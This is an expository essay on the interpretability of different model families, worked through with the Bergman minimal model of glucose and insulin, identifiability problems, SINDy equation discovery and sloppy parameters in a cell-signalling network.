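# How interpretable are differential-equation models, statistical learners, neural networks and fuzzy rule-based systems?

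## What it means to understand a model

A mathematical model is a set of expressions from which a person or a computer can work out one quantity given others, such as a patient's blood glucose an hour from now given the last meal and the last dose of insulin. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand such a model. Two models can forecast the same quantity about equally well but differ greatly in interpretability. One may consist of three equations whose every term a physiologist can explain, and the other of a million numbers that have no meaning individually. The difference matters to a doctor deciding whether to act on a forecast and to a scientist who hopes to learn about the body from the model. It is less clear what interpretability consists of. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) examined how machine-learning papers use the word and concluded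 that it covers several distinct ideas, which researchers seldom separate.

### Parameters, fitting and prediction

Take a cup of coffee cooling in a room at 20 °C. Physics supplies a simple model of its temperature T:

dT/dt = −k(T − 20)

The left side is the rate at which the cup's temperature changes, and the right side makes that rate proportional to the temperature difference between the cup and the room. k is a parameter, a number in the model that someone sets by measurement or by fitting to data. If k is 0.05 per minute, a cup at 80 °C in a 20 °C room starts out losing 0.05 × 60 = 3 degrees a minute and cools more slowly as it nears room temperature.

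To find k for a particular cup, we measure its temperature every few minutes and choose the value of k that brings the calculated temperatures closest to the measured ones. This is called fitting, or training in machine learning, and closeness is usually measured by the sum of the squared differences between calculated and measured values. *Nonlinear System Identification* (Schoukens and Ljung, 2019), a guide for engineers who build models from measurements, adds a validation step, which means checking whether the fitted model solves the problem it was meant for. The fair test is how well the model predicts cases that were not used in fitting, because a model with enough parameters can match its fitting data almost exactly and still be wrong about new cases.

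### Four families of model

The coffee equation is a first-principles model, meaning that its form comes from knowledge of how the system works and data mainly set the parameters. Many first-principles models are differential equations, which give rates of change. Physiologists have written such equations for glucose and insulin.

To build a statistical learner, an analyst chooses a general form and fits the rest to data. The simplest form is a weighted sum, such as (with invented numbers) price of a flat = 20,000 + 3,000 × area − 500 × age, which puts a ten-year-old flat of 50 square metres at 165,000. An additive model replaces each weighted input with a curve and adds up the curves. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and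 colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network linking diseases to symptoms, from which a doctor can compute the probability of each disease given a patient's symptoms.

Neural networks also get their parameters from data, but they pass the inputs through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to it, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose a network takes two numbers, a and b. One neuron in its first layer computes a − b, another computes b − a, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The second layer adds the two outputs, which gives the distance between a and b. For 7 and 4, the first layer gives 3 and 0, and the network returns 3. For 4 and 7, it gives 0 and 3, and the network again returns 3. Large networks repeat this arithmetic with millions or billions of weights, all set by training.

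A fuzzy rule base is a set of IF-THEN rules written in ordinary words, such as IF the room is cold THEN set the heater high, and IF the room is mild THEN set it low. The words "cold" and "mild" each have a membership function, a curve giving the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a temperature fits the word. If 16 °C is cold to degree 0.6 and mild to degree 0.4, and "high" means 80% power and "low" means 10%, both rules apply in part. The system then averages their outputs, weighted by those degrees, to get 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 10 = 52% power. An expert can write the rules, or an algorithm can derive them from data.

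### White, grey and black boxes

Engineers call a model a white box if theory fully explains its inner workings, a grey box if theory explains them in part, and a black box if none of them are expressed in terms a person understands. Schoukens and Ljung divide these shades further, from "snow-white" to "pit-black". On their account, a model is no longer snow-white if even one physical constant must be estimated from data. The coffee equation is therefore slightly grey, as are nearly all working models, because we rarely know all of a system's constants. *From Hybrid Mechanistic—Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Samadi and Schuppert, 2026) describes a darker grey model of a bioreactor, a vessel in which cells grow. Fixed equations track the mass going in and out, while a component trained on data supplies the cells' growth rate. According to *When Everyone Can Build a Model*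 (van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska, 2026), AI tools that write code now let biologists build such mixed models without much training in modelling.

The colours are a limited guide to how well a model can be understood, because researchers use them in two ways. Schoukens and Ljung rank models by how much prior knowledge went into them. Machine-learning researchers often use the same words for how easily a person can explain the result, which is why *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) counts linear regression, the fitted weighted sum, as a white box. The flat-price formula is a white box in this sense, but it uses no theory of housing, so it would fall towards the dark end of Schoukens and Ljung's scale. A physical model built from thousands of differential equations may be nearly white on that scale,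 although nobody can keep all of it in mind.

### Three senses of transparency

Lipton's own answer to the muddle was to split transparency, the opposite of being a black box, into three properties.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. The coffee equation and the two-layer network above both qualify. Models in any family usually lose this property by becoming too large. Lipton argues that weighted sums, rules and decision trees (flow charts of yes-or-no questions) are not inherently readable, since a long enough rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Size can also be ambiguous, because a decision tree can be enormous while the path that any one case takes through it stays short.

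A model is decomposable if a person can state the meaning of each input, parameter and step on its own. For example, the weight of 3,000 on area is the extra price per square metre. If an anonymous or heavily processed quantity replaced area, its weight would mean nothing to a buyer.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a weighted sum, mathematicians can prove that training finds a single best answer. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks, which have many layers.

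Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat the three as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable. That seems too strong, because a person can add up three weighted inputs by hand without knowing what the inputs are.

### Understanding a model and understanding the world with it

All three properties describe a person's grasp of the model itself. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, separates this from understanding with a model, where the model is an instrument for learning about the system that produced the data. A person can have the first without the second, as an example in Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* shows. The economist Thomas Schelling put two types of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. Any coin with fewer than 30% of its own type among its neighbours moves to the nearest free square, until every coin stays put. The board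 ends up segregated. A child can follow this model, and it establishes that mild preferences could produce segregated neighbourhoods, but for many years nobody had evidence on whether they do so in real cities. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon link uncertainty.

Sullivan argues that link uncertainty, the lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it represents, limits what scientists can learn from neural networks more than opacity does. Räz and Beisbart dispute this. Schelling chose the rule for his checkerboard model and could state it in a sentence, so anyone can reason about what the board will do. The rule inside a trained network came from fitting, and nobody can state it so briefly. This difference counts against the claim that opacity hardly matters, but the checkerboard still shows that a model can be entirely clear and teach nothing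 reliable about the world.

### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

Understanding can come from the model itself or from a post-hoc explanation. A readable model, such as a weighted sum, is its own explanation because the weights a person reads are the ones that produce the output. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. One such method explains a single prediction of an opaque model by fitting a small weighted sum that imitates the model for inputs close to that one. Another trains a second model to put reasons into words.

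Explaining a model after the fact leaves its accuracy intact, but the explanation may be wrong about the model. Rizzo and colleagues distinguish a faithful explanation, which describes what the model computes, from a plausible one, which convinces the user. An explanation can be either without being the other. Lipton notes that people, too, readily give reasons for their decisions, though they may have reached those decisions by a quite different process. For such reasons, *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) urges researchers to focus on readable models, though whether such models are less accurate is in dispute. Rizzo and colleagues doubt that the line between readable models and black boxes is so sharp. In their view, every model is explainable to some degree, and a formula that a statistician reads at a glance may be close to a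 black box for everyone else.

### The usual ranking

Despite these cautions, researchers tend to rank the families in much the same order, with equations and rules as clear, statistical models somewhere in between, and neural networks as opaque. *Integrating Mechanistic and Data-Driven Models for Neurological Disorders through Differentiable Programming* (2026) calls first-principles models white boxes because they offer a scientific basis for the phenomenon, and deep-learning models black boxes because they rest on data alone. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025) also calls mechanistic models interpretable and neural networks opaque. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues class weighted sums, trees, rules, additive models and Bayesian models as transparent, and hold that all multilayer neural networks need post-hoc explanation. They favor fuzzy rules in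 particular because these are expressed in words.

The ten cases below test that claim. Three of them concern type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the body makes little or no insulin and the patient has to supply it, so equations, a neural network and fuzzy rules are all applied to the same problem.

### Four questions

"Clear" and "opaque" are too coarse for such a test. Four questions do better.

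1. Do the parts stand for something outside the model? If they do, a person can check them against independent knowledge, sometimes by measuring the thing directly.
2. Can a person follow the calculation? Someone who can is able to trace a bad output back to the step that caused it.
3. Do the data single out this reading? If quite different parameter values fit equally well, the story that goes with any one set may be an accident of the fitting.
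4. Does the reading predict what happens when someone changes an input? Treating a patient or steering a machine consists of changing inputs.

Simulatability concerns whether a person can follow the model's calculation. Decomposability concerns both that and whether the model's parts stand for anything. Neither addresses the remaining two questions, and a model can look clear while failing them.

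An electric motor is a good example. With no load on the shaft, physics gives the motor's speed ω under a voltage u as

dω/dt = αω + βu, where α = −(b/J + c²/(RJ)) and β = c/(RJ)

Here R is the electrical resistance of the winding, b the friction, J the inertia of the rotor (how hard it is to change its speed) and c the strength of the magnetic coupling. An engineer could measure each of these on a workbench, so the model does as well as possible on the question about parts. But as Schoukens and Ljung point out, records of voltage and speed yield only the combinations α and β. Halving the resistance while doubling the inertia and the friction leaves both combinations unchanged, so two different motors can produce identical records, and fitting the model to those records cannot tell them apart.

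A parameter is identifiable if the available data can fix it to one value. Van Aalst and colleagues distinguish structural non-identifiability, where even noise-free measurements of the same outputs would not determine the value, from practical non-identifiability, where the available data are too poor. The motor's constants are structurally non-identifiable. Someone who only wants to predict the speed at a new voltage can do so from α and β. But someone who plans to rewind the motor with half the resistance also needs to know how much of α came from friction and how much from the magnetic term, which the records cannot determine. Biologists face the same problem when a drug alters one rate in a large network of reactions. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) prefers mechanistic models for causal questions about the brain, but warns that their parameters may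 be non-identifiable.

A weighted sum can mislead even when its arithmetic is easy to follow. Lipton imagines one that predicts a person's risk of flu, with vaccination among its inputs. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. If frail people get the vaccine more often and also catch flu more often, a model without those inputs will associate the vaccine with illness. The model may still forecast well, but someone who read the weight as the effect of vaccination would get the direction of that effect wrong.

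Van Aalst and colleagues distinguish, for example, the blood pressure to expect in patients who take a drug from the blood pressure to expect if a doctor gave it to them. Data from observing patients can supply the first directly, but the second also requires knowledge of what causes what. A close fit also doesn't show that a model has the causes right. In a case they constructed, the best-fitting choice of inputs predicted that a higher dose would raise blood pressure, when a higher dose actually lowered it.

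## A three-equation model of glucose and insulin

Blood carries glucose, a sugar, to the body's tissues. Insulin, a hormone from the beta cells of the pancreas, lowers blood glucose by making muscle take up more of it and the liver release less. In the summer of 1978 Richard Bergman, an electrical engineer who had moved into physiology, and Claudio Cobelli, a bioengineer from Padua, spent six weeks looking for the simplest equations that could reproduce this process. The paper appeared in 1979, and researchers call the result the minimal model. It is a first-principles model small enough to work through by hand. Zahedifar and Keymasi Khalaji (2022), in *Control of blood glucose induced by meals for type-1 diabetics*, who used it to test a method of dosing insulin automatically, write it as follows:

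dG/dt = −p1(G − Gb) − GX + D

dX/dt = −p2X + p3(I − Ib)

dI/dt = −n(I − Ib) + u

### The equations term by term

G is the concentration of glucose in the blood, in milligrams per decilitre. Gb is the basal level, the concentration after a night without food, and p1 sets how fast glucose returns to it, much as k set how fast the coffee approached room temperature. Bergman (2021), in *Origins and History of the Minimal Model of Glucose Regulation*, calls this effect glucose effectiveness, because it works without any rise in insulin. D is glucose arriving from a meal. GX is the glucose that insulin removes each minute, so if X is 0.01 per minute, insulin removes 1% of the glucose every minute.

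X grows while the insulin in the blood, I, is above its own basal level Ib, and it fades at the rate p2. The last equation clears insulin from the blood at the rate n while a pump or an injection adds it at the rate u. For people who still make insulin, a term for the pancreas takes the place of u. Zahedifar and Keymasi Khalaji give these values for a patient with type 1 diabetes:

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit | Value |
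|---|---|---|---|
| Gb | basal glucose | mg/dl | 90 |
| Ib | basal insulin | µU/ml | 7 |
| p1 | return of glucose to basal without extra insulin | per minute | 0 |
| p2 | fading of insulin's action | per minute | 0.0142 |
| p3 | build-up of that action per unit of insulin above basal | per minute² per µU/ml | 0.000015 |
| n | clearance of insulin from the blood | per minute | 0.2814 |

A reader can work out from these numbers how long insulin and its effect last in the patient. A quantity that fades at a rate r halves every 0.693/r minutes, so extra insulin in the blood halves in about two and a half minutes, while its action, X, takes 49 minutes to halve. Ten minutes after a pump stops, nearly all the extra insulin has left the blood, but most of its effect on glucose is still to come.

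### Insulin sensitivity and a worked steady state

Suppose a pump holds insulin at a constant level above basal. X climbs until it fades as fast as it builds up, which happens when p2X = p3(I − Ib). Dividing by p2 gives

X = (p3/p2)(I − Ib) = SI × (I − Ib)

The ratio SI = p3/p2 is insulin sensitivity, the extra fraction of glucose the body clears per minute for each unit of insulin above basal. For the patient in the table, SI is about 0.001. Neither parameter alone measures insulin sensitivity, since p2 also sets how quickly insulin's action builds up and fades.

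Glucose settles where the right side of its own equation is zero. With no meal, D = 0, and rearranging gives

G = p1Gb / (p1 + X)

Suppose a person has p1 = 0.03 per minute, Gb = 90 mg/dl and SI = 0.0005, and insulin is held 20 µU/ml above basal. Then X settles at 0.0005 × 20 = 0.01 per minute, and G settles at 0.03 × 90 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 67.5 mg/dl. A steady drip of glucose that adds 1 mg/dl each minute would raise G to (2.7 + 1) / 0.04 = 92.5 mg/dl.

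The effect of a change in SI is easy to predict. SI enters only through X, which is in the denominator, so a higher SI means lower glucose. Doubling SI to 0.001 doubles X to 0.02, and without the drip G falls to 2.7/0.05 = 54 mg/dl. The drop below 90 less than doubles, from 22.5 to 36, because insulin now clears a fraction of a smaller amount of glucose and the pull back towards 90 is stronger. Both 67.5 and 54 are under 70 mg/dl, the level below which Zahedifar and Keymasi Khalaji count glucose as dangerously low. Since SI and the extra insulin appear only as a product, a person whose sensitivity doubles needs 10 extra units instead of 20 to stay at 67.5.

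For the patient in the table, p1 = 0, so the same formula gives a steady state of zero glucose for any insulin above basal. At X = 0.01, glucose would halve every 69 minutes indefinitely. A real body would resist this fall, partly by releasing glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose and that the original model left out. This is a serious fault in the model, but a reader can find it with one line of algebra, and that is a large part of what it means for a model to be easy to follow.

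### What X stands for

G and I are concentrations that a laboratory can measure in a blood sample, whereas X was added to the model to delay insulin's effect on glucose. Doctors had been sampling blood about once an hour during glucose tests, but Ziya Ider, a graduate student in Bergman's laboratory, injected glucose into a vein and took a sample every minute for three hours. Bergman and Cobelli used the measured insulin as an input, so their equations had to reproduce only the glucose curve, and tried candidate models in order of complexity. The simplest let glucose decay with no role for insulin. Others let the removal of glucose level off at high concentrations, or spread glucose over two compartments. No model reproduced the curve until insulin was made to act after a delay, and Bergman and Cobelli chose the sixth candidate.

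According to *A critical review of mathematical models and data used in diabetology* (Boutayeb and Chetouani, 2006), the model had to fit the data and rest on physiology, and its parameters had to have a physiological interpretation and values that could be estimated from the data with reasonable precision. The model is interpretable partly because its developers rejected candidates that were hard to interpret.

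Boutayeb and Chetouani also relay the criticism that X is an artificial, unobservable variable, and *Evidential Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes it as "a more abstract quantity" than glucose or insulin. Bergman answers that X represents insulin in the fluid between cells. Insulin has to cross from the blood into this fluid before it can act on muscle, and it crosses slowly. To check this, the laboratory measured insulin in lymph from muscle, as a stand-in for the fluid, and found that the rate at which the body disposed of glucose followed the insulin in the lymph.

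That is good evidence for the delay, and it is independent of the fitting. X is still not quite a measured quantity, because it is a rate and insulin in lymph is a concentration. X also covers the slow fall in the liver's output of glucose. Insulin binds to the liver quickly, so this slow fall was puzzling until further laboratory experiments traced it to fat tissue. Insulin gradually reduces the fatty acids that fat releases, and the liver responds to that reduction. X therefore combines two processes that happen to run at similar speeds.

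Other equations put the delay elsewhere. *Modeling the dynamics of glucose, insulin, and free fatty acids* (Murillo, Li and Castillo-Chavez, 2019) uses a model with no X, in which insulin acts on glucose at once and the pancreas is slow to respond to glucose. The paper reports that models of this type also match clinical observations. So a good fit alone would not have shown where the delay lies, and the main evidence for its location is the lymph measurements.

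SI has been tested more directly against the standard measure of insulin sensitivity, the glucose clamp. In a clamp, a technician infuses insulin and adjusts a glucose drip to keep blood glucose constant. People who are more sensitive to insulin need more glucose. The procedure is painful, laborious and expensive, as Murillo and colleagues note, so SI, which comes from a simple injection test, would be useful if it agreed with the clamp. In dogs the two measures correlated at 0.82. In people, after conversion to the same units, the line relating them had a slope close to 1 and passed through the origin. Bergman was a co-author of these comparisons. A rival group under Gerald Reaven found poor agreement in insulin-resistant patients, whose tissues respond weakly to insulin. Bergman accepted the point and changed the test, first adding a drug that makes the pancreas release insulin and later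 an injection of insulin itself, 20 minutes after the glucose.

### When readings cannot fix a parameter

An extra dose of insulin should help for reasons of identifiability. As with the motor, the problem can be structural, meaning that even perfect readings would not determine a parameter. Suppose we know a person's glucose at every instant but never measure insulin. If we halve p3 and assume that insulin was always twice as far above basal, the product p3(I − Ib) is unchanged at every moment, and so are X and G. Insulin sensitivity is then half as large, but we cannot detect the difference from glucose readings.

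Villaverde and Banga (2017), in *Dynamical compensation and structural identifiability of biological models*, found this in a related model that follows glucose, insulin and the mass of beta cells. Its parameters include insulin sensitivity and a secretion gain, which sets how much insulin a given mass of beta cells releases. They tested 28 combinations of measured quantities and unknown parameters. Insulin sensitivity was never identifiable from glucose alone, even when the other four parameters were known. It was identifiable whenever insulin was measured. The choice of measurements matters because a fit to glucose alone can return any of infinitely many pairs of values, some of which imply insulin curves that no real person could have.

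This ambiguity corresponds to a process in the body. If insulin sensitivity halves in this model, the beta cells grow over some months until their mass and the insulin level have both doubled, and the glucose curve after a meal returns to exactly what it was. Once this has happened, the curve no longer shows that sensitivity has changed. Physiologists had described this process as a way the body keeps glucose steady. *Dynamic compensation, parameter identifiability, and equivariances* (Sontag, 2017) showed that, mathematically, it amounts to structural non-identifiability.

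Antal, Chesebro and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Occam's razor*, reached a similar result with a different method. They trained a neural network to reproduce the model's glucose curves from its six parameters, passing the parameters through a narrow layer. The narrowest layer that still worked held four numbers. Insulin sensitivity and the secretion gain mattered only through their product.

The product may be enough to forecast glucose after the next meal, but it is not enough to choose a dose. Two people could have the same glucose curve after every meal even though one has half the sensitivity and twice the insulin of the other. The same injected dose would lower glucose only about half as far in the less sensitive person. An injection of known size can therefore distinguish the two cases, whereas meals cannot.

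The problem remains in type 1 diabetes, even though a pump can record nearly all the insulin that enters the body. The equations need the concentration in the blood, which depends on the volume the dose spreads through. That volume differs between people and also has to be estimated in the fit. *Sensitivity-driven Personalization of a Glucoregulatory Model for Digital Twin Therapeutics* (2026) describes fitting a larger glucose model to individual patients. The estimates of four parameters, including an insulin sensitivity and the volume for insulin, often hit the limits that the researchers had set. They did not test identifiability, but they suspect that some parameters were compensating for others. Intensive care records contain no insulin measurements, which causes a similar difficulty. According to *Interpretable Forecasting of Physiology in the ICU Using Constrained Data Assimilation*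 (2023), a fitting method can then shift the unmeasured insulin up or down as far as necessary to match the glucose.

If a laboratory measures both glucose and insulin, the minimal model is structurally identifiable. Practical non-identifiability remains, because the SI and p1 terms both lower glucose after an injection, and their effects can be hard to separate with few, noisy readings. Docherty, Chase and colleagues (2011), in *A graphical method for practical and informative identifiability analyses of physiological models*, measured this problem in a closely related model. They took parameter values from two real people, a young man with normal glucose tolerance and an insulin-resistant woman of 57, simulated 100 tests on each with random errors of 3.5% in the glucose readings, and re-estimated the parameters each time. The SI estimates varied by about 3% for the man and 45% for the woman,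 while estimates of the equivalent of p1 varied by 80% and 124%.

The cause is visible in the first equation. The term with p1 changes sign when glucose dips below basal, and from then on it pushes glucose up while insulin still pushes it down. The man's glucose dipped below basal and the woman's never did, so the two terms had nearly the same shape throughout her test. When Docherty and colleagues added a second dose of insulin to the simulated test, large enough to force a dip, the variation in the woman's SI fell from 45% to 7%. They warn that doing this to a patient within an hour could be dangerous. Bergman's change to the test after Reaven's objection has a similar effect. The unmodified test is least reliable for insulin-resistant people, the group doctors most want to measure. Equation models with dozens or hundreds of parameters usually have many more that the data can't determine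 precisely.

### Equations learned from data

People who knew some physiology proposed the candidates for the minimal model. *Discovering governing equations from data* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2015) introduced SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), a way to find equations with much less prior knowledge. Its main assumption is that most physical systems obey equations with only a few terms.

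The cooling cup shows how it works. An analyst records the temperature T at many moments and estimates the rate of change from successive readings. Next comes a library of candidate terms, say a constant, T and T². Ordinary least squares then finds the weights that best reproduce the rates. With slightly noisy data this might give

dT/dt = 0.97 − 0.048T − 0.00002T²

The algorithm sets every weight smaller than a chosen threshold (here 0.01) to zero, then refits the remaining terms. It repeats both steps until no more terms drop out. The result is dT/dt = 1.00 − 0.05T, which is the coffee equation multiplied out.

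*An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (Li, Larrañaga and colleagues, 2026) explains that a threshold set too high removes real terms, while one set too low keeps spurious ones. It also advises rescaling the candidate terms first, because a tiny weight on a large quantity such as T² may still matter. Noise does most damage when the analyst estimates rates of change, so newer versions of the method avoid that step or fit many random subsets of the data and check which terms recur.

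Brunton and colleagues tested SINDy on the Lorenz system, three equations with seven terms in total that produce chaotic motion. Given simulated data and a library of more than fifty candidate terms for each equation, the algorithm picked the right terms and estimated their weights to within 0.03% of the true values. The resulting equations are as readable as those in a physics textbook and much easier to read than a neural network fitted to the same curves.

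The learned equation comes without a derivation, though. A physicist knows that the 1.00 in the cup's equation is 0.05 times the room temperature, 20 °C. If the cup is moved to a room at 25 °C, the physicist changes the constant to 1.25. Someone who has only the learned equation has no reason to change it and will keep predicting that the coffee cools to 20 °C. The analyst could add the room's temperature to the library, but that would help only if the records covered rooms at different temperatures.

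Brunton and colleagues hoped SINDy would find equations like Newton's laws, which explained the ellipses Kepler had fitted to the planets' positions and also covered motions that nobody had yet observed. Their own example of a fluid flowing past a cylinder shows that it can easily find equations that, like Kepler's ellipses, only fit the data. Behind the cylinder the flow sheds whirls in a regular rhythm, and they summarised it with three numbers, x and y for the whirls and z for the average flow. With data that included the flow on its way to the steady rhythm, the algorithm found terms such as xz, a product of two quantities, which agrees with the known physics of fluids. With data from the steady rhythm alone, it left out z and found cubic terms such as x(x² + y²). In the steady rhythm z is very nearly equal to x² + y², so both sets of equations fit those data equally well, but only the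 set with xz is right about what happens when something disturbs the flow. The motor example had a similar problem, but here the data leave open which terms belong in the equations as well as how large they are.

*The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) reports learned equations that contain none of the true terms yet predict held-out data perfectly, so passing this usual check does not show that a fitted model has captured the true law. If two equations agree on every state that the system visits, more data of the same kind cannot tell them apart, but better experiments can. *LLM-ACES* (2026) describes a system in which a language model guides the search for equations and each new experiment is chosen based on the candidates that remain. This recovered the true equations more faithfully than fitting a fixed set of records. The second insulin dose in the glucose test also helps to tell candidate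 equations apart.

SINDy also needs the right quantities in the data. Li and colleagues give the example of a pendulum, which has a one-term equation if the analyst records its angle and a far messier one if a camera records the horizontal and vertical position of the weight. Quantities that nobody records are harder still, and *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems* (2026) lists hidden variables among the field's main challenges. X in the minimal model is a hidden variable, so standard SINDy, given Ider's records of glucose and insulin, could have tried the product GI but not GX. Biology also produces curves that a short list of standard functions describes poorly. *Sparse and nonparametric estimation of equations governing dynamical systems* (Pillonetto, Giaretta and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines a few library terms with a free-form curve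 fitted to the data. This makes the method more flexible, but nobody can write the free-form part as a short formula.

When some of the physics is known, an analyst can write it into the model and let the algorithm find the rest. Li and colleagues do this for a simulated four-propeller drone. Rigid-body mechanics supplies the terms for gravity and rotation, so the regression has to find only the forces and torques that the propellers and the air produce. An engineer can rely on the gravity term at any angle of flight, but the data support the learned terms only for the manoeuvres in the flight records.

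## Larger equation models: a cell-signalling network and a climate model

A patient reader can work through the minimal model with pencil and paper. Biologists and climate scientists also build much larger models from equations whose terms an expert can explain one by one. These models are still decomposable in Lipton's sense, but nobody could calculate their output by hand.

### A network of 28 equations

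PC12 cells, a line derived from a rat adrenal tumour, divide when exposed to epidermal growth factor (EGF) but become neuron-like after long exposure to nerve growth factor (NGF). Both proteins bind to receptors on the cell's surface and set off a series of proteins inside, each activating the next until the signal reaches one called Erk. EGF activates Erk briefly, while NGF keeps it active, and this difference seems to determine whether the cell divides or becomes neuron-like.

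Brown, Hill and colleagues (2004), in *The statistical mechanics of complex signaling networks*, wrote the relay as 28 differential equations with 48 rate parameters. A typical term gives the speed at which an active protein E converts its target S:

speed = k × E × S / (K + S)

Here k is the top speed per unit of E, and K is the amount of S at which E works at half that speed. A biochemist can explain every such term and could measure k and K in a test tube, although the values inside a living cell may differ. Few measurements existed, so Brown and colleagues fitted all 48 parameters to 68 data points on the activity of six proteins. The fitted model reproduced the brief response to EGF and the lasting response to NGF, but the fit left every parameter poorly determined, with plausible values spanning more than a factor of 50.

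### Stiff and sloppy combinations

Two numbers are enough to show how this happens. Suppose two substances decay at rates k1 and k2, and we can measure only the total that remains:

y = exp(−k1 t) + exp(−k2 t)

| k1 | k2 | y at t = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.736 | – |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.739 | +0.5% |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.666 | −9.5% |

In the second row, one substance decays more slowly and the other faster, and the effects nearly cancel. A measurement with a 2% error determines the sum of the rates fairly well but their difference hardly at all.

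With 48 parameters, nobody could find such combinations by trial, so researchers calculate them from a sensitivity matrix. They first calculate how much y changes when each parameter changes by a small fraction. At k1 = k2 = 1, raising either rate by 1% lowers y by 0.00368, a sensitivity of −0.368. The matrix has a row and a column for each parameter, and each entry is the product of the row parameter's and column parameter's sensitivities, summed over all measurements. In the two-parameter example with one measurement, all four entries are 0.368² = 0.135.

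Each eigenvector of this matrix describes a way of changing the parameters together, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly that change affects the data. The squared change in y is roughly the eigenvalue times the squared size of the step. Raising both rates by the same fraction is one eigenvector, with eigenvalue 0.27. If both go up by 0.1, the squared step is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so the predicted squared change in y is 0.27 × 0.02 = 0.0054. Its square root is 0.074, close to the actual drop of 0.070. Raising one rate and lowering the other by the same fraction is the second eigenvector, with eigenvalue 0. The matrix does not capture the 0.5% change in the table because it describes only very small steps.

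A second measurement helps less than one might hope. If the rates are 0.9 and 1.1 and we measure at t = 1 and t = 3, the eigenvalues are about 0.31 and 0.0015. Uncertainty is proportional to one over the square root of the eigenvalue, so the difference between the rates is about 14 times as uncertain as their sum. Researchers call parameter combinations with large eigenvalues stiff and those with small ones sloppy.

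Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, calculated the matrix for 17 published models, including the growth-factor model. The others covered subjects such as body clocks, metabolism and cell division, and the models had from about ten to more than two hundred parameters. The eigenvalues of all 17 spanned many powers of ten. In all but one, the largest was more than a million times the smallest, so the least constrained combination of parameters was over a thousand times less certain than the most constrained. The eigenvalues were also spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so there is no natural place to divide the combinations that matter from those that don't.

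More data would not have solved the problem. When Gutenkunst and colleagues assumed ideal data on every molecule, with a hundred times as many readings as parameters and 10% error, most of the models still had many parameters with an uncertainty above 100%. By contrast, Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues (2007) found in *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* that fitting a plane to data, which amounts to fitting a weighted sum, gives eigenvalues of about the same size. In this respect, the simplest statistical learner therefore does better than a biochemist's equations.

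### Sound predictions from loose parameters

Because data can leave a model's parameter values uncertain, Gutenkunst and colleagues advised modellers to focus on predictions rather than on estimating those values precisely. Brown and colleagues had already shown how to do this by running the model with 704 sets of parameter values, all consistent with the data. Where the runs give the same prediction, it doesn't depend on the uncertainty that the data left in the parameters.

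They tried this on a branch of the network that runs through a protein called PI3K and dampens Erk. They expected that blocking PI3K would let EGF keep Erk active and so turn the cells into neurons. The model runs consistently predicted that Erk would switch off again anyway. When the team blocked PI3K with a drug, Erk did switch off, and the cells did not become neurons. The model had predicted this correctly when its builders had not, even though they did not know any of its rates to within a factor of 50.

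Measuring the rates one by one would have been a poor substitute. Only 24 of the 48 rates matter for this prediction, but Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated that an experimenter would need to measure all 24 to within 25% to predict as precisely. For about 18 of the 24, knowing that one rate only to within a factor of 1,000 made the prediction useless, even with the other 23 measured precisely.

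The two decaying substances show why. If we know k1 exactly but k2 only roughly, we can predict y only roughly. But if we have measured y at t = 1, we can predict y at t = 1.2 to within about 5% without knowing either rate, even if one is four times the other. Errors in the parameters can offset each other when the parameters are fitted to the system's behaviour, but not when they are measured separately.

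This is a good defence of forecasting with the model, but a much weaker defence of reading it as an account of the cell. Gutenkunst and colleagues concede that one pathway with adjusted parameters may stand in for two parallel pathways in the real system. *Simulating is not always understanding* (Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues, 2026) argues that if the output barely depends on most of the parameters, reproducing it gives almost no evidence about those parameters or the mechanism they describe.

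One example is the clock that makes cells in a frog embryo divide about every 40 minutes. A detailed model with 13 parameters could match that period for about 85% of the combinations of two rates, the rates at which the cell makes and destroys a key protein, because the other 11 parameters could be adjusted to compensate. A model with 3 parameters, which included a measured on-off curve, matched the period for only about 2% of the combinations. Measuring the period therefore narrows down the two rates a lot in the small model and hardly at all in the large one.

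A good part of the gap between 85% and 2% probably comes from the extra measurement the small model received. Gelens and colleagues argue that the measured curve would not pin down the large model's 11 internal parameters, since it depends on all of them at once. That seems right, but a large model constrained to match the same curve would still behave much like the small one.

### Better experiments or a smaller model

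Some of the uncertainty in the parameters depends on which experiments people do. Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014), in *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, showed that perfect data on every molecule would in principle determine the parameters of the growth-factor model. In a simulated chain of 14 reactions, well-chosen experiments reduced the average parameter uncertainty to about 5%, although the eigenvalues remained widely spread.

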